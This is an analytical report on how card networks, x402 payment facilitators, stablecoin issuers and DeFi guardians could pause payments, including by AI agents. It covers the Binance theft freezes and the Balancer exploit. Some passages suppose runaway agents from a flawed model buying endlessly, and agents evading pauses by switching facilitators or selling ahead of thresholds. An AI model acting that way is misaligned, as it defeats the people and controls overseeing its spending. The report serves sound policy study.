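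The episode also shows that a card network can't stop a payment that another company processes, even if the card carries the network's logo. Neither American network could have stopped an agent in Russia from buying from Russian shops in 2022. Halting agents' card purchases would require the cooperation of national processors wherever they handle domestic payments.

The five days are a poor guide to how fast a network could act, because Visa and Mastercard were winding down a business and had banks and travellers to consider. Refusing a payment takes no longer than approving one, so most of the delay in halting agent purchases would come from deciding to do it.

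### The Visa outage of June 2018

Visa's outage in Europe on Friday, June 1, 2018 gives some idea of the effects of stopping a card network. A piece of network equipment partly failed in one of Visa's two European data centres, and the backup did not take over properly. Visa later told the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that about 5.2 million payments had failed over roughly ten hours, around a tenth of those attempted. Shoppers had to abandon their purchases or find another way to pay. Mastercard payments still worked, as did many cash machines.

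Those failures came from a partial fault, and deliberately stopping the whole network would do far more damage. Halting only agent tokens would not affect people paying for themselves, and at present it would stop very few purchases. But to stop agents that pay with ordinary cards, as people do, a network would have to refuse those cards too. Agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases even over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, so refusing ordinary cards would block at least 99 purchases by people for every one by an agent.

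## The x402 payment protocol and the companies that relay its payments

Card networks have little control over the small payments that programs make to one another, most of which go over x402. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, developed this protocol with the internet company Cloudflare and launched it in May 2025. x402 has no card network or issuing bank, and its nearest equivalent is the facilitator, a service that relays payments. Coinbase runs the largest facilitator, which has handled roughly half of all x402 payments.

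### One payment and who can refuse it

As in the coffee-data purchase, the seller's server answers a request with its price, and the agent's software signs an authorization to pay. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the authorization and the steps that follow. The authorization states the payer, the payee, the amount, a start and end time, and a one-time number that prevents anyone from using the authorization twice. The server first has its facilitator check the signature, the amount, the time limits and the buyer's balance. It then prepares the goods and has the facilitator settle the payment. The facilitator submits the transfer and pays the blockchain's fee, called gas, and the server delivers the goods once the transfer has gone through.

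The seller can turn the agent away at the start, and the buyer's wallet software can block the signature, for example when the agent has reached a spending limit. The facilitator can refuse to check the payment or to settle it. During settlement, the issuer of USDC can block the transfer by freezing an address or pausing the token, and whoever orders transactions on the blockchain could leave the transfer out.

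The seller, not the agent, chooses the facilitator. According to *CDP Facilitator*, Coinbase's service already declines payments involving addresses that are under US sanctions or that its screening marks as high-risk. Sellers connect with a key tied to their account, so Coinbase could presumably cut off one seller, or pause all of them by switching off the service.

The timing of a refusal matters because the seller does its work between the check and the settlement, and some sellers also deliver then. Wang and colleagues found that Coinbase's official software for one popular web framework sent the goods after the check, whether or not the payment later went through. None of Coinbase's seven official server packages could undo a seller's work after a failed settlement. If a facilitator stopped all checks and settlements at once, some sellers would go unpaid for work they had already done.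 In an orderly pause, the facilitator would refuse new checks but still settle payments that had already passed the check.

### Why a refusal may not stop the payment

A facilitator never holds the buyer's money. The buyer signs an authorization that fixes the amount and the recipient, and the facilitator only delivers it. How the buyer wrote the authorization determines whether someone else could deliver it instead.

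x402 payments in USDC on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, use the token's transferWithAuthorization function. The stablecoin company Eco explains that anyone can submit such a transfer if the payer has signed it. If Coinbase refuses a payment, the seller can therefore send the same authorization to another facilitator or submit it directly to the blockchain. *ERC-3009*, the Ethereum standard that defines this function, also has a stricter version that only the payee can submit. With that version, the seller could still submit the payment directly but could not have another facilitator do it.

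The x402 specification for fixed-price payments, *Scheme*, allows two other methods. For tokens that lack the function, a shared contract makes the transfer, and any facilitator can call it because its code does not check the caller. A buyer with a programmable account can instead delegate the transfer to a facilitator. Another facilitator could then use the authorization only if the buyer's delegation also covered that facilitator.

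Solana, the other main blockchain for x402, gives the facilitator more control. The buyer signs a complete transaction that names the facilitator's account as the fee payer. If the facilitator withholds its signature, the transaction is useless and the buyer has to sign a new one for a different facilitator. Software can do that in moments, but only after the seller's server offers new terms.

Time limits are a smaller obstacle. In the specification's example, an authorization lasts 65 seconds, so a seller on Base would have about a minute to send it elsewhere. Once it expires, the agent can sign another at no cost.

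Letting anyone submit a payment has risks that might lead designers to give facilitators more control. Cantina's *Coinbase x402*, a security audit, examined a payment type in which the buyer signs a maximum and the facilitator fills in the final charge. The signature did not cover the final charge, so an outsider could interfere by submitting the payment first. Coinbase has fixed the flaw. Naming the facilitator in the signature is one way to prevent such interference, but then nobody else could submit that payment if the facilitator refused.

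### How much money moves over x402

Blockchains are public, so anyone can count x402 payments, but the published totals differ widely. Hodge, writing for the analytics firm TRM Labs in September 2026, counted everything that known facilitators had settled on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. USDC made up 99.6% of the value. He then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Visa and Artemis removed payments they identified as tests or wash activity, in which people pay themselves to inflate the figures.

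Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed count of x402 payments in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* They searched the Base blockchain for the mark that a signed USDC transfer leaves, and kept those submitted by any of 30 known facilitators. They then traced where the payers' money came from and where the sellers' money went.

| Count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
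| Hodge, everything | May 2025 to about September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Hodge, after screening | same | not stated | $25.6 million |
| Visa and Artemis, after filtering | May 2025 to April 21, 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues, Base, everything | September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues, Base, payments to apparent outsiders | same | 20.5 million | $12.8 million |

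Most of the gap between $52.7 million and $15.0 million arises because Hodge's headline figure is unfiltered and Visa's is filtered. Visa's figure is more fairly compared with Hodge's screened total of $25.6 million. Visa's count also stops more than four months earlier, and the two filters remove different things. Ling and colleagues found another $9.0 million on Solana, which brings their unfiltered total to $53.2 million by June, slightly more than Hodge found on three blockchains by September. This difference is probably due to different lists of facilitators and different rules for recognizing a payment.

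On Base, 21% of the payments were circular, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed within groups of wallets that appeared to be linked, usually because one account had funded them all. Only 15% went to anyone else. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of one another. Such payments cost almost nothing because facilitators pay the gas. The payments also raise a service's position in public rankings based on the number of payments.

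Linked wallets do not prove that trade is fake, since a company may hold wallets for many real customers. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from apparently independent buyers to services in Coinbase's public catalogue. The amount of genuine trade could be much higher, because many real services may not be listed there.

### Agents and scripts leave the same record

None of these totals measures spending by AI agents. A script that buys the same weather data every hour and an agent that decides to buy it produce identical entries on the blockchain. Hodge used two tests to try to identify agents. The looser one counted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required the pattern to last for months and the payer either to appear in a public agent registry or to have paid more than one seller.

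The tests put agents' share of the screened $25.6 million at between 0.6% and 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. Both tests assume that agents shop around, so they would count an agent that buys one dataset at one price every day as a script. The true share could therefore be higher.

Ling and colleagues found that payers of services in the catalogue were much busier at some hours than others, while linked wallets were active almost evenly around the clock. This suggests that the catalogue's customers follow human routines, but it can't show whether a person's agent or an ordinary program made the payment. The blockchain also does not record whether the seller delivered anything.

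A circuit breaker run by a facilitator could not pause only the agents, because the facilitator cannot tell them apart from ordinary scripts. The number of payments would also be a poor trigger, because anyone could inflate it to set off a halt on purpose. When the three wallets started paying themselves, daily payments on Base jumped by about two million. A similar jump today would cost about $2,000 at Coinbase's current fee of a tenth of a cent per payment, or less through a free facilitator.

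### Coinbase's share

Ling and colleagues found that Coinbase handled 64% of the payments on Base and 63% of their value. The top five of the 30 facilitators handled 97% of the payments, so an agreement among five companies could in principle cover nearly all of those payments. On Solana, a company called Dexter handled 68% and Coinbase less than 2%. Wang and colleagues, whose blockchain data end in December 2025, counted 77.2 million payments overall for Coinbase, 33.0 million for PayAI and 24.1 million for Dexter.

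These shares cover long periods and may not reflect recent changes. The research firm Four Pillars estimated in early 2026 that Solana was by then carrying 82% of genuine x402 payments. If so, a pause at Dexter might have stopped more real trade than a pause at Coinbase.

Payers and recipients are even more concentrated. Ling and colleagues measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one party has everything. It exceeds 0.98 for both groups on both blockchains. Three addresses received more than half of all payments on Base, and one received 65% on Solana. Blocking those addresses would stop most x402 payments without involving a facilitator. But the busiest addresses mostly belong to groups of linked wallets, so blocking them would stop very little trade.

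### If Coinbase paused for an hour

Between January and June 2026, Base carried about 145,500 x402 payments a day, or 6,100 an hour. If Coinbase still relayed 64% of them, an hour's pause by Coinbase would have stopped about 3,900 payments. At Coinbase's average of 32 cents a payment, they would have been worth about $1,200 in total.

The effect on real trade would have been much smaller. If the proportions for the whole period applied, fewer than 600 of those payments would have gone to anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. Identifiable sales to services in the catalogue would have fallen by about $18. Hodge's estimate of agent spending comes to only $7 to $15 an hour across all facilitators. But the number of payments can rise quickly. On the busiest day of late 2025, x402 carried about 3.5 million payments on the two blockchains. At that rate, Coinbase, with half the market,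 would have stopped more than 70,000 payments in an hour.

All these figures assume that no seller switches to another facilitator, but switching is easy for an attentive seller. x402's *Facilitators* lists eight production services and says that anyone can run one. Dexter requires no account, and PayAI requires no key. A seller would have to change a setting, restart the server and check that payments worked, which could take only minutes.

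Few sellers seem to have a second facilitator ready. Wang and colleagues found that only 3,629 of 53,576 servers, or 6.77%, had used more than one. This figure may understate how many sellers have a backup, because a facilitator that has never handled a payment for a seller does not appear in that seller's blockchain records. They also identified servers by payment address, so a seller with a separate address for each facilitator would be counted as several sellers with one facilitator each.

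*How We Replaced Our x402 Payment Facilitator in a Single Afternoon*, by the pseudonymous developer whiteknightonhorse, describes how the developer's company, APIbase, stopped settling payments through Coinbase. APIbase sells access to 576 software tools and was settling about 869 payments a day. It had used up its free allowance, and Coinbase had rejected its identity documents three times. The developer wrote about 350 lines of code around the free x402 software, put roughly $10 in a wallet to pay for gas, and began submitting the payments directly. Customers saw errors for a few minutes because of mistakes in restarting the servers.

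The new system had settled only about 15 payments when the developer published the account. A less skilled seller would need longer. The developer also found that the standard software does not try a second facilitator when the first fails, and had to add that feature. If Coinbase paused while a seller without this feature was asleep, the seller would stay offline until morning or until Coinbase resumed.

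Other facilitators could probably afford the extra work. Submitting an hour of Coinbase's payments on Base would cost about $10, based on Ling and colleagues' main estimate of gas costs. Their security is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators and found that each broke at least one of eight basic security rules. In two cases, they confirmed that a buyer could obtain goods without paying. A seller who switches in a hurry could choose a less secure facilitator than the one that paused.

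Coinbase, the largest facilitator, introduced fees on January 1, 2026, and the largest lasting fall in the number of payments on Base began that day. Payments fell even though free facilitators were available, which suggests that much of the traffic disappeared instead of moving. But some of the biggest groups of linked wallets were shutting down at about the same time, and Ling and colleagues could not separate the effect of the fees from that of the shutdowns. Buyers who need data to finish a job would have more reason to find another way to pay than people making payments to climb a ranking.

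A pause could also look more effective than it was. Trackers such as Dune, a blockchain data service, identify x402 payments partly by the addresses of known facilitators. If sellers began submitting payments themselves from new addresses, the trackers would show a fall in trade even if there had been none. Sellers appear to do this rarely for now. Of the 140.3 million signed USDC transfers on Base in the period Ling and colleagues studied, only 3.6 million came from outside the known facilitators, and many of those were unrelated to x402.

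### MPP and payments that settle later

In March 2026, Stripe and Tempo launched a rival protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), with contributions from Visa. It settled about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 payments in its first few weeks. Visa describes MPP as a two-party design, so the buyer and seller do not need a facilitator. MPP can also settle in ordinary money, and blockchain trackers miss those payments.

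On Tempo's blockchain, MPP works in two ways. A "charge" is a separate payment for each request. In a "session", the buyer locks up money on the blockchain, the seller tallies what the buyer uses, and the two settle later. A halt on new blockchain transactions would stop charges immediately, but an open session could probably continue until the locked money ran out. Coinbase now offers something similar for x402, in which a seller collects signed vouchers and claims thousands of payments in one transaction. A seller that can check the vouchers itself could keep trading through a short pause and collect the money afterwards.

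Some sellers already accept both protocols. APIbase takes USDC over x402 on Base and over MPP on Tempo, so an agent that could not pay through one protocol could try the other.

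## Stablecoin freezes after the Binance theft of October 2026

A seller that settles its own x402 payments bypasses Coinbase and every other facilitator. But the payment is nearly always a transfer of USDC, and Circle, the American company that issues USDC, can stop it. Tether has similar power over USDT, the main rival token. Both companies used this power on October 29, 2026, when hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

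### The controls in the tokens

A stablecoin is a list of balances in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The issuer holds keys to that program, and according to Circle's description of the USDC contract, each key has a separate job. With the "blacklister" key, Circle can bar one address from sending or receiving USDC (an issuer freeze). With the "pauser" key, it can stop all transfers, along with the creation and destruction of tokens (a global pause). An issuer freeze works like a kill switch, while a global pause is closer to a circuit breaker, although somebody at Circle has to decide to use it.

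During a pause, Circle can still add addresses to the blacklist or remove them, so it could stop all transfers, look for the faulty wallets, block them and reopen for everyone else. But the two reasons it gives for pausing are a serious bug and a serious theft of keys, which don't cover a surge of purchases by agents.

Circle can also replace the contract's code. In principle, it could add a true circuit breaker that paused transfers automatically once they passed some threshold. The circuit breaker could use only addresses, amounts and timing, so it couldn't distinguish agents from people.

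Tether's contract on Ethereum has a blacklist and a pause too. Tether can also destroy the tokens at a blocked address and issue replacements to somebody else. It has returned about $1.2 billion after past incidents, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). Circle's contract has no function for destroying tokens at a blocked address. The companies Circle authorizes to destroy USDC can destroy only tokens they own, so frozen USDC stays where it is until Circle lifts the block or changes the code.

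A stablecoin has a separate contract on each blockchain, with its own blacklist and pause. Freezing an address on Ethereum does not freeze the same owner's tokens on Tron, another blockchain. If Circle paused USDC on Base, agents could still pay with it on Solana.

### From the first withdrawal to the first freeze

Exchanges keep some customer money in internet-connected wallets so that software can pay withdrawals without waiting for a person. The attackers got Binance's own systems to sign their transactions. Blockchain records show how the money left, and *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) traces it step by step.

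Binance's largest Ethereum wallet held more than $2.5 billion in 64 assets, and emptying it one payment at a time would have taken 64 signatures. The attackers instead used a newer Ethereum feature that lets a wallet's owner sign an instruction that puts the wallet under another program's control. The instruction works only if it carries the wallet's next transaction number, which kept changing as Binance paid its customers, so the attackers got fifty copies signed with consecutive numbers. One copy had the right number, and the attackers then emptied the wallet in a single transaction.

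Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives the times of the freezes, as recorded by the analytics firm TRM Labs. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, describes the alarm and the public announcements. Together with Donnelly's record, they give this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | Binance's wallets start sending money to the attackers |
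| 20:24 | One transaction takes about $2.53 billion from the largest Ethereum wallet |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the security group SEAL, contacts Tether |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 21:15 | Binance announces that it is investigating a possible security issue |
| 22:01 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
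| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 |
| 00:08 | A committee that oversees the Arbitrum network moves about $30 million out of the attackers' wallet |

Tether made its first large freeze 56 minutes after the first withdrawal and 37 minutes after the main sweep. Monahan raised the alarm more than halfway through those 56 minutes, so noticing the theft took longer than responding to it. Tether's freeze came 23 minutes after the alarm, and Circle's came three minutes after Tether's.

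Both issuers kept finding and blocking addresses. Whale Alert (2026), a service that tracks large transfers, recorded a freeze of 66 million USDT on Tron at 21:21, which was probably part of the same response. By 21:25, the heads of both companies had announced freezes totaling about $2.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reports that Ari Redbord of TRM Labs gave the same total for roughly the first hour.

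People at several companies reached this decision quickly, but it would be slow for a market of AI agents. At the pace of x402's busiest day in late 2025, about 136,000 payments would go through in 56 minutes, and the sellers would already have delivered most of the goods.

### What the freezes missed

The main sweep took 1.6 billion USDT, but the receiving wallet held only 971 million when Tether froze it. The attackers had already moved the rest, and Tether later froze some of it in other wallets. Circle's first freeze caught the full 823 million USDC that the attackers had drawn from a second Binance account in withdrawals of 780 million and then 43 million.

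The attackers knew that an issuer could freeze the tokens, so they sold about 325 million USDT for some 122,300 ether, Ethereum's own currency. According to Novaknown, the price they got was more than 10% worse than the market price. Much of the loss became profit for other traders, including $59.9 million for people and bots that exploited the price differences.

Another 300 million USDT went into JustLend, a lending service on Tron. Tether could presumably block JustLend's address, but the service pools its customers' money, so the block would also trap other depositors' tokens. Agents that pay through a shared contract would create the same problem, because the issuer can freeze the whole contract but not one customer's share of it.

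Ether and bitcoin have no issuer, so nobody could freeze the attackers' holdings on the Ethereum and Bitcoin networks. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* estimates that the attackers still held roughly $2.4 billion. By November 7, they had also converted about $175 million of stolen assets into some 2,300 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026).

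The mix of stolen assets mattered more than the speed of the response. The hackers who robbed the exchange Bybit in February 2025 took almost nothing but ether, which has no issuer to freeze it, and the freezes caught only about 3% of the money. The Binance haul included billions of dollars in tokens that do have an issuer. Payments over x402 also use such tokens, and for now Circle can freeze the tokens used in nearly all of these payments. That share would fall if sellers began to accept a token that nobody can freeze.

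### Why the totals differ

| Source of the count | Taken | Frozen or recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, 00:30 UTC on October 30 | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion | 42% |
| Chainalysis | about $6.4 billion | about $2.8 billion | 44% |
| Elliptic, by November 3 | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | 44% |
| Binance, November 3 | $6.34 billion | $2.85 billion | 45% |

Like TRM Labs, Chainalysis and Elliptic are companies that trace money on blockchains. Elliptic's figures come from Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026), and Binance's come from Chowdhary. The four estimates of the amount taken differ by less than 2%, which could easily be due to differences in the prices used for dozens of tokens or in the transfers counted.

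The frozen totals differ more because the companies counted at different times. Binance reported $2.54 billion at 23:35 UTC, less than an hour before TRM's count, and more freezes followed. Binance later reported about $3 billion, then revised this to $2.85 billion in its November 3 report. The amount Ripple froze was also disputed. *Masks Off* (Torpey, 2026) cites a claim by Binance's co-founder Yi He that Ripple froze roughly $200 million, but TRM counted only the 40.5 million RLUSD. The attackers also took 233 million XRP, a separate currency linked to Ripple, which Ripple could not freeze.

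According to accounts of the theft, Tether and Circle froze $2.4 billion in the first hour, and the attackers kept ether and bitcoin worth a separate $2.4 billion. Donnelly puts the unfreezable assets higher, at $3.33 billion, apparently because he includes other currencies.

### Circle's policy and the law

Six months earlier, Circle had refused to act in a similar case. On April 1, 2026, attackers stole about $270 million to $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on Solana. They converted much of it to USDC and moved roughly $230 million of that to Ethereum. Analysts thought Circle had about six hours to block the money while it was being moved, according to Particle.news' *Circle Defends USDC Freeze Policy, Urges Circuit Breakers After Drift Hack*.

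Circle's chief strategy officer, Dante Disparte, defended the company in a post on April 10. He described the power to freeze as "not discretionary" and dependent on lawful orders, as quoted in AMBCrypto's *Circle defends USDC freeze policy after Drift exploit*. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that a private company would face a "moral quandary" if it froze people's money on its own judgment (Fortune, 2026). He has a point, since a company that can freeze a thief's money without an order can do the same to anyone else's.

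Circle has drawn complaints about more than Drift. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator, alleged that it had done too little in 15 cases since 2022, involving more than $420 million, according to Gizmodo. Prosecutors in New York State told US senators in January 2026 that Circle had refused freeze requests from law enforcement that came without a court order, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. Requiring a court order is stricter than the policy Allaire has described publicly, under which a direction from law enforcement is enough. Getting a court order can take far longer than a thief needs to move the tokens.

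The main American law on stablecoin freezes is the GENIUS Act of July 2025. It allows a company to issue payment stablecoins only if the company is technically able to freeze, seize or destroy them and obeys lawful orders to do so. American exchanges may offer tokens from foreign issuers such as Tether only if those issuers meet a similar condition. An order must come from a court or an authorized federal agency, identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal. The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027, and the Treasury was still writing rules under it in April 2026 (Anderson, 2026, *Circle Defends USDC Freezing Powers After $270M Drift Protocol Exploit*).

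These provisions require an issuer to act on an order, but they don't settle what it may do without one. Circle asked Congress to define when issuers can or must freeze tokens. Inabinet (2026) reports in *Circle CEO Defends Much-Critiqued Response to Drift Hack* that Allaire also wants legal protection for issuers that freeze tokens. An issuer that paused a whole token on its own initiative would have even more reason to worry about lawsuits.

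In October, Circle acted within an hour of the first withdrawal and said it was working with law enforcement. Either an agency asked for the freeze very quickly, or Circle applied its policy more loosely than in April. Torpey quotes Amanda Fischer, a former chief of staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who wrote that issuers freeze when it suits them and only sometimes claim to need a court order.

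Tether is more willing to freeze funds. According to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, Tether freezes wallets on the US sanctions list as a standing policy and freezes others without an official request, based on its own analysis of blockchain data. But it coordinates many of its freezes with US agencies. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain infrastructure company, counts more than 2,800 addresses blocked this way.

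### Freezes that catch other people

An issuer may block an address that belongs to somebody who did nothing wrong. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) gives the example of a person who unknowingly receives stolen tokens in a private trade. EMM Legal warns that the same can happen to an exchange, an investment fund or a company's treasury.

Daodu also reports that some of the wallets frozen after the theft did not belong to the hackers. At least one of those freezes was sensible, because the attackers could still take whatever arrived in Binance's own compromised wallet when World Liberty Financial blocked USD1 there at 22:26. Daodu does not identify an innocent bystander whose money an issuer froze that night, so the scale of any wrongful freezing is unclear.

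Binance's own emergency measures hurt many more people. The exchange halted withdrawals, and customers who had borrowed to trade could not deposit more money to support their positions. It closed some of those positions at a loss and promised to repay the customers. Stopping a payment can therefore cost someone money if they needed to make it by a deadline.

An owner whose tokens are wrongly frozen may wait a long time to get them back. In an opinion piece in *Crypto*, Santi (2026) objects that issuers act without a judge or a deadline and earn interest while the tokens stay frozen. At an assumed rate of 4%, the reserves backing $2.4 billion in tokens would earn about $260,000 a day. This gives issuers a financial reason not to hurry when someone asks for their money back, though it doesn't show that they freeze money for profit.

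In November, Abu Dhabi court papers reportedly required 18 companies, including Circle, to keep the tokens stolen from Binance locked until a hearing on December 1, according to Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen* (2026). Binance has also tried to use court orders against the holders of the stolen bitcoin. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes how Binance sends them notices through bitcoin transactions. These notices can warn other people not to accept the coins, but they can't stop the holders from moving them.

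### Runaway agents and the global pause

Suppose a flaw in a popular AI model makes 50,000 agents on Base buy the same data over and over. Nobody has stolen anything, and each wallet has a lawful owner who allowed the agent to spend.

Identifying the wallets of runaway agents would be a bigger obstacle than the number of wallets. Within five days of the Binance theft, Elliptic had identified about 12,000 wallets and more than 40,000 transactions connected with it, but its investigators could trace the money from known wallets. Runaway agents may share nothing except a model, and the blockchain does not record which model controls a wallet.

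If the agents all paid one seller, Circle could blacklist the seller's address instead. A blacklisted address can't send or receive USDC, so those purchases would end, but the buyers could still spend elsewhere. This would work only briefly against an uncooperative seller, because an x402 seller states its address with each price and could supply a new one. It would also punish a seller that might have done nothing wrong.

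A court could order Circle to freeze a thief's address, but it is hard to see what order would cover thousands of people whose software is buying too much. Even if their purchases broke a law, someone would have to identify the accounts first, and under the policy it described in April, Circle would not freeze them until a court ordered it to.

A global pause stops everyone, so it does not require identifying the runaway agents. It would reach every runaway agent that pays in USDC on that blockchain, including those that submit their own payments without a facilitator. It would also stop wages, savings withdrawals and trades by people who have never used an agent. Anyone who needed to send USDC to protect a loan could lose their collateral, much as Binance's customers lost their positions. Agents still spend so little over x402 that a pause today would harm everyone else far more than the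 agents' purchases could.

Neither Tether nor Circle appears to have paused its whole token during the Binance theft. Accounts of that night describe freezes of particular addresses, and Circle's description of its contract gives no example of a past pause. There was a case for pausing USDT on Ethereum when Monahan made contact, because the attackers could not then have sold any more of it while Tether looked for their wallets. But every other holder would also have been unable to transfer USDT there for half an hour or so. If the largest crypto theft on record did not justify a pause, a burst of unwanted data purchases is unlikely to justify one.

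A pause triggered at a published threshold could also set off a rush to sell. The attackers accepted a loss of more than 10% to get out of USDT before a freeze, and agents that expected a pause could similarly sell USDC for ether within seconds as transfers neared the threshold. Those sales would count as transfers and bring the pause closer, like the magnet effect in share markets. They could also push USDC below a dollar, which might lead people with no connection to agents to sell as well. Circle could avoid this rush by pausing without warning, but the pause would then depend on the judgment of one company's staff.

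## Emergency pauses and guardian keys in decentralized finance

Circle's global pause would stop everyone who holds USDC on a blockchain from moving it. Many services built on such tokens have their own narrower pauses. In these services, known as decentralized finance (DeFi), smart contracts lend, exchange and store money without a bank. Because thefts are frequent, the people who run DeFi services have had a lot of practice at stopping software that moves money by itself.

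### How a program pauses itself

A smart contract consists of functions, such as deposit, borrow and withdraw, that other people's software can call. To make the contract pausable, its programmers add an on/off value, called a flag, that each function checks before doing anything else. If the flag is on, the blockchain rejects the call. Only addresses belonging to a guardian (a person, committee or key with emergency powers) can change the flag. Developers have to plan for the pause early, and *Defending the Peg* (2026), a study of stablecoin security, describes it as part of a contract's initial design.

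Guardians exist because protocols are usually changed by a vote of their token holders, which is slow. A vote to pause withdrawals at Lido, a service that earns income on customers' ether, could take several days, according to Lido's *GateSeal*. Most protocols therefore let a few people stop the contract immediately and leave the repair, and often the restart, to a vote.

### Who holds the keys

The guardian of Aave, a large lending protocol, is a multisig, a wallet that acts only when enough keyholders sign, in this case four of seven. Aave keeps the signers' names secret to protect them from attackers. An earlier plan from Aave (2024) had nine named members and required five signatures. Over the past year, most signers typically took between two and ten minutes to sign. The guardian has a wallet on each of 19 networks, so stopping Aave everywhere would take a separate set of signatures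 on each. Aave plans four scheduled checks of the signers a year and one surprise drill.

Compound, another lender, has a "pause guardian", which Lewellen describes as a single role or small group that can quickly halt particular functions. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a kill switch at the lender Liqwid that needs only one signature from the core team. If the protocol's price data fail, the team can use the switch to halt, within 5 to 15 minutes, the batching step that processes users' queued transactions together.

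MakerDAO, now called Sky, had a more drastic mechanism, an emergency shutdown that would have closed the whole system and returned customers' collateral. Sky has since abandoned it, which Elem and Talmon attribute to the risk of a malicious shutdown and the huge effort of unwinding every position. They found no major protocol that had carried out a full shutdown by vote during a crisis.

Arbitrum's Security Council oversees a whole network and can do much more than pause. Basis Desk reports that the council temporarily replaced the software that relays transactions into Arbitrum, which let it move coins out of an attacker's address without the attacker's key. The council did this in April 2026, after a theft from the protocol KelpDAO, and again after the Binance theft.

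| Design | Who can act | Signatures needed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave's guardian | Seven unnamed signers | 4 | Assets that the guardian has not paused |
| Liqwid's kill switch | Core team | 1 | Functions that do not depend on batching |
| Lido's GateSeal | A committee of six | 3 | Contracts outside the sealed group |
| MakerDAO's shutdown (abandoned) | Token holders | Set by the protocol's rules | Return of collateral |
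| Arbitrum's Security Council | Twelve members | 9 | The network, while the council moves particular funds |

### Limits that need no guardian

All these designs rely on people to decide when to step in, so they are closer to kill switches than to circuit breakers. ERC-7265, a proposed Ethereum standard, would let a protocol cap how much of a token can leave within a set period. Once withdrawals pass the cap, the contract either blocks further withdrawals or holds the tokens for a cooling-off period. A lender with $100 million and a cap of 10% an hour would lose about $10 million to a thief before the cap stopped the withdrawals. But frightened customers could also trigger the cap, and anyone who knew about the cap would have a reason to withdraw before the others, as in the magnet effect.

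*Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* (2024) considers another automatic limit, which stops an account from using a contract repeatedly within a short time. An attacker could get around it by spreading calls across many accounts. The paper also warns that such limits can make it harder for DeFi services to build on one another.

In January 2026, Linea, an Ethereum-based network, began using a system that checks transactions before they run. Elem and Talmon explain that a protocol specifies conditions that must never occur, such as a healthy loan going bad within one transaction. The network's operator simulates each transaction and drops any that would cause one of these conditions. This can stop a theft that takes only one transaction, which is too fast for any guardian to stop. However, it can only prevent harm that someone has described in advance.

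### The Balancer exploit of November 2025

Balancer is an exchange on which people trade against shared pools of tokens. On November 3, 2025, an attacker exploited a rounding error in one kind of pool on several networks. Check Point Research puts the theft at $128.6 million in under 30 minutes.

Balancer had given these pools a pause function that expired after a fixed time, so that users could eventually be sure nobody would interfere. It had expired on the older version 5 pools, but many version 6 pools could still be paused. According to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, Balancer detected the attack at 07:46 UTC. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that emergency controls from the security company Hypernative triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that the version 6 pools stopped a minute later. ForkLog calls the pause automatic, but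 Elem and Talmon say that Balancer's team triggered it after Hypernative's warning. By Check Point's timing, most of the stolen money had probably gone before the pools stopped.

The pause still protected $19.3 million. The paused pools entered a "recovery mode" that let customers withdraw their share of the tokens (Crypto Radar News, 2025), and large customers such as Crypto.com did so.

The only way to protect an older pool was to take the money before the attacker did. Several "white hats", who take money in order to return it, rescued about $3.9 million, according to Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*. Balancer and the security company Certora later removed another $4.1 million from older pools that nobody had yet attacked. StakeWise, which issues two of the stolen tokens, destroyed about $20 million worth of them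 in the attacker's wallet and issued replacements.

Balancer's final report puts the amount taken at $121.1 million and the amount "protected or recovered" at $45.7 million. The second figure includes the $19.3 million in paused pools, which the attackers never took. Subtracting only the other $26.4 million leaves a net loss of about $94.7 million, nearly the same as the $94.8 million that Elem and Talmon cite from the same report. AMBCrypto subtracts the full $45.7 million, so its figure for what the attackers kept, $75.4 million, is too low.

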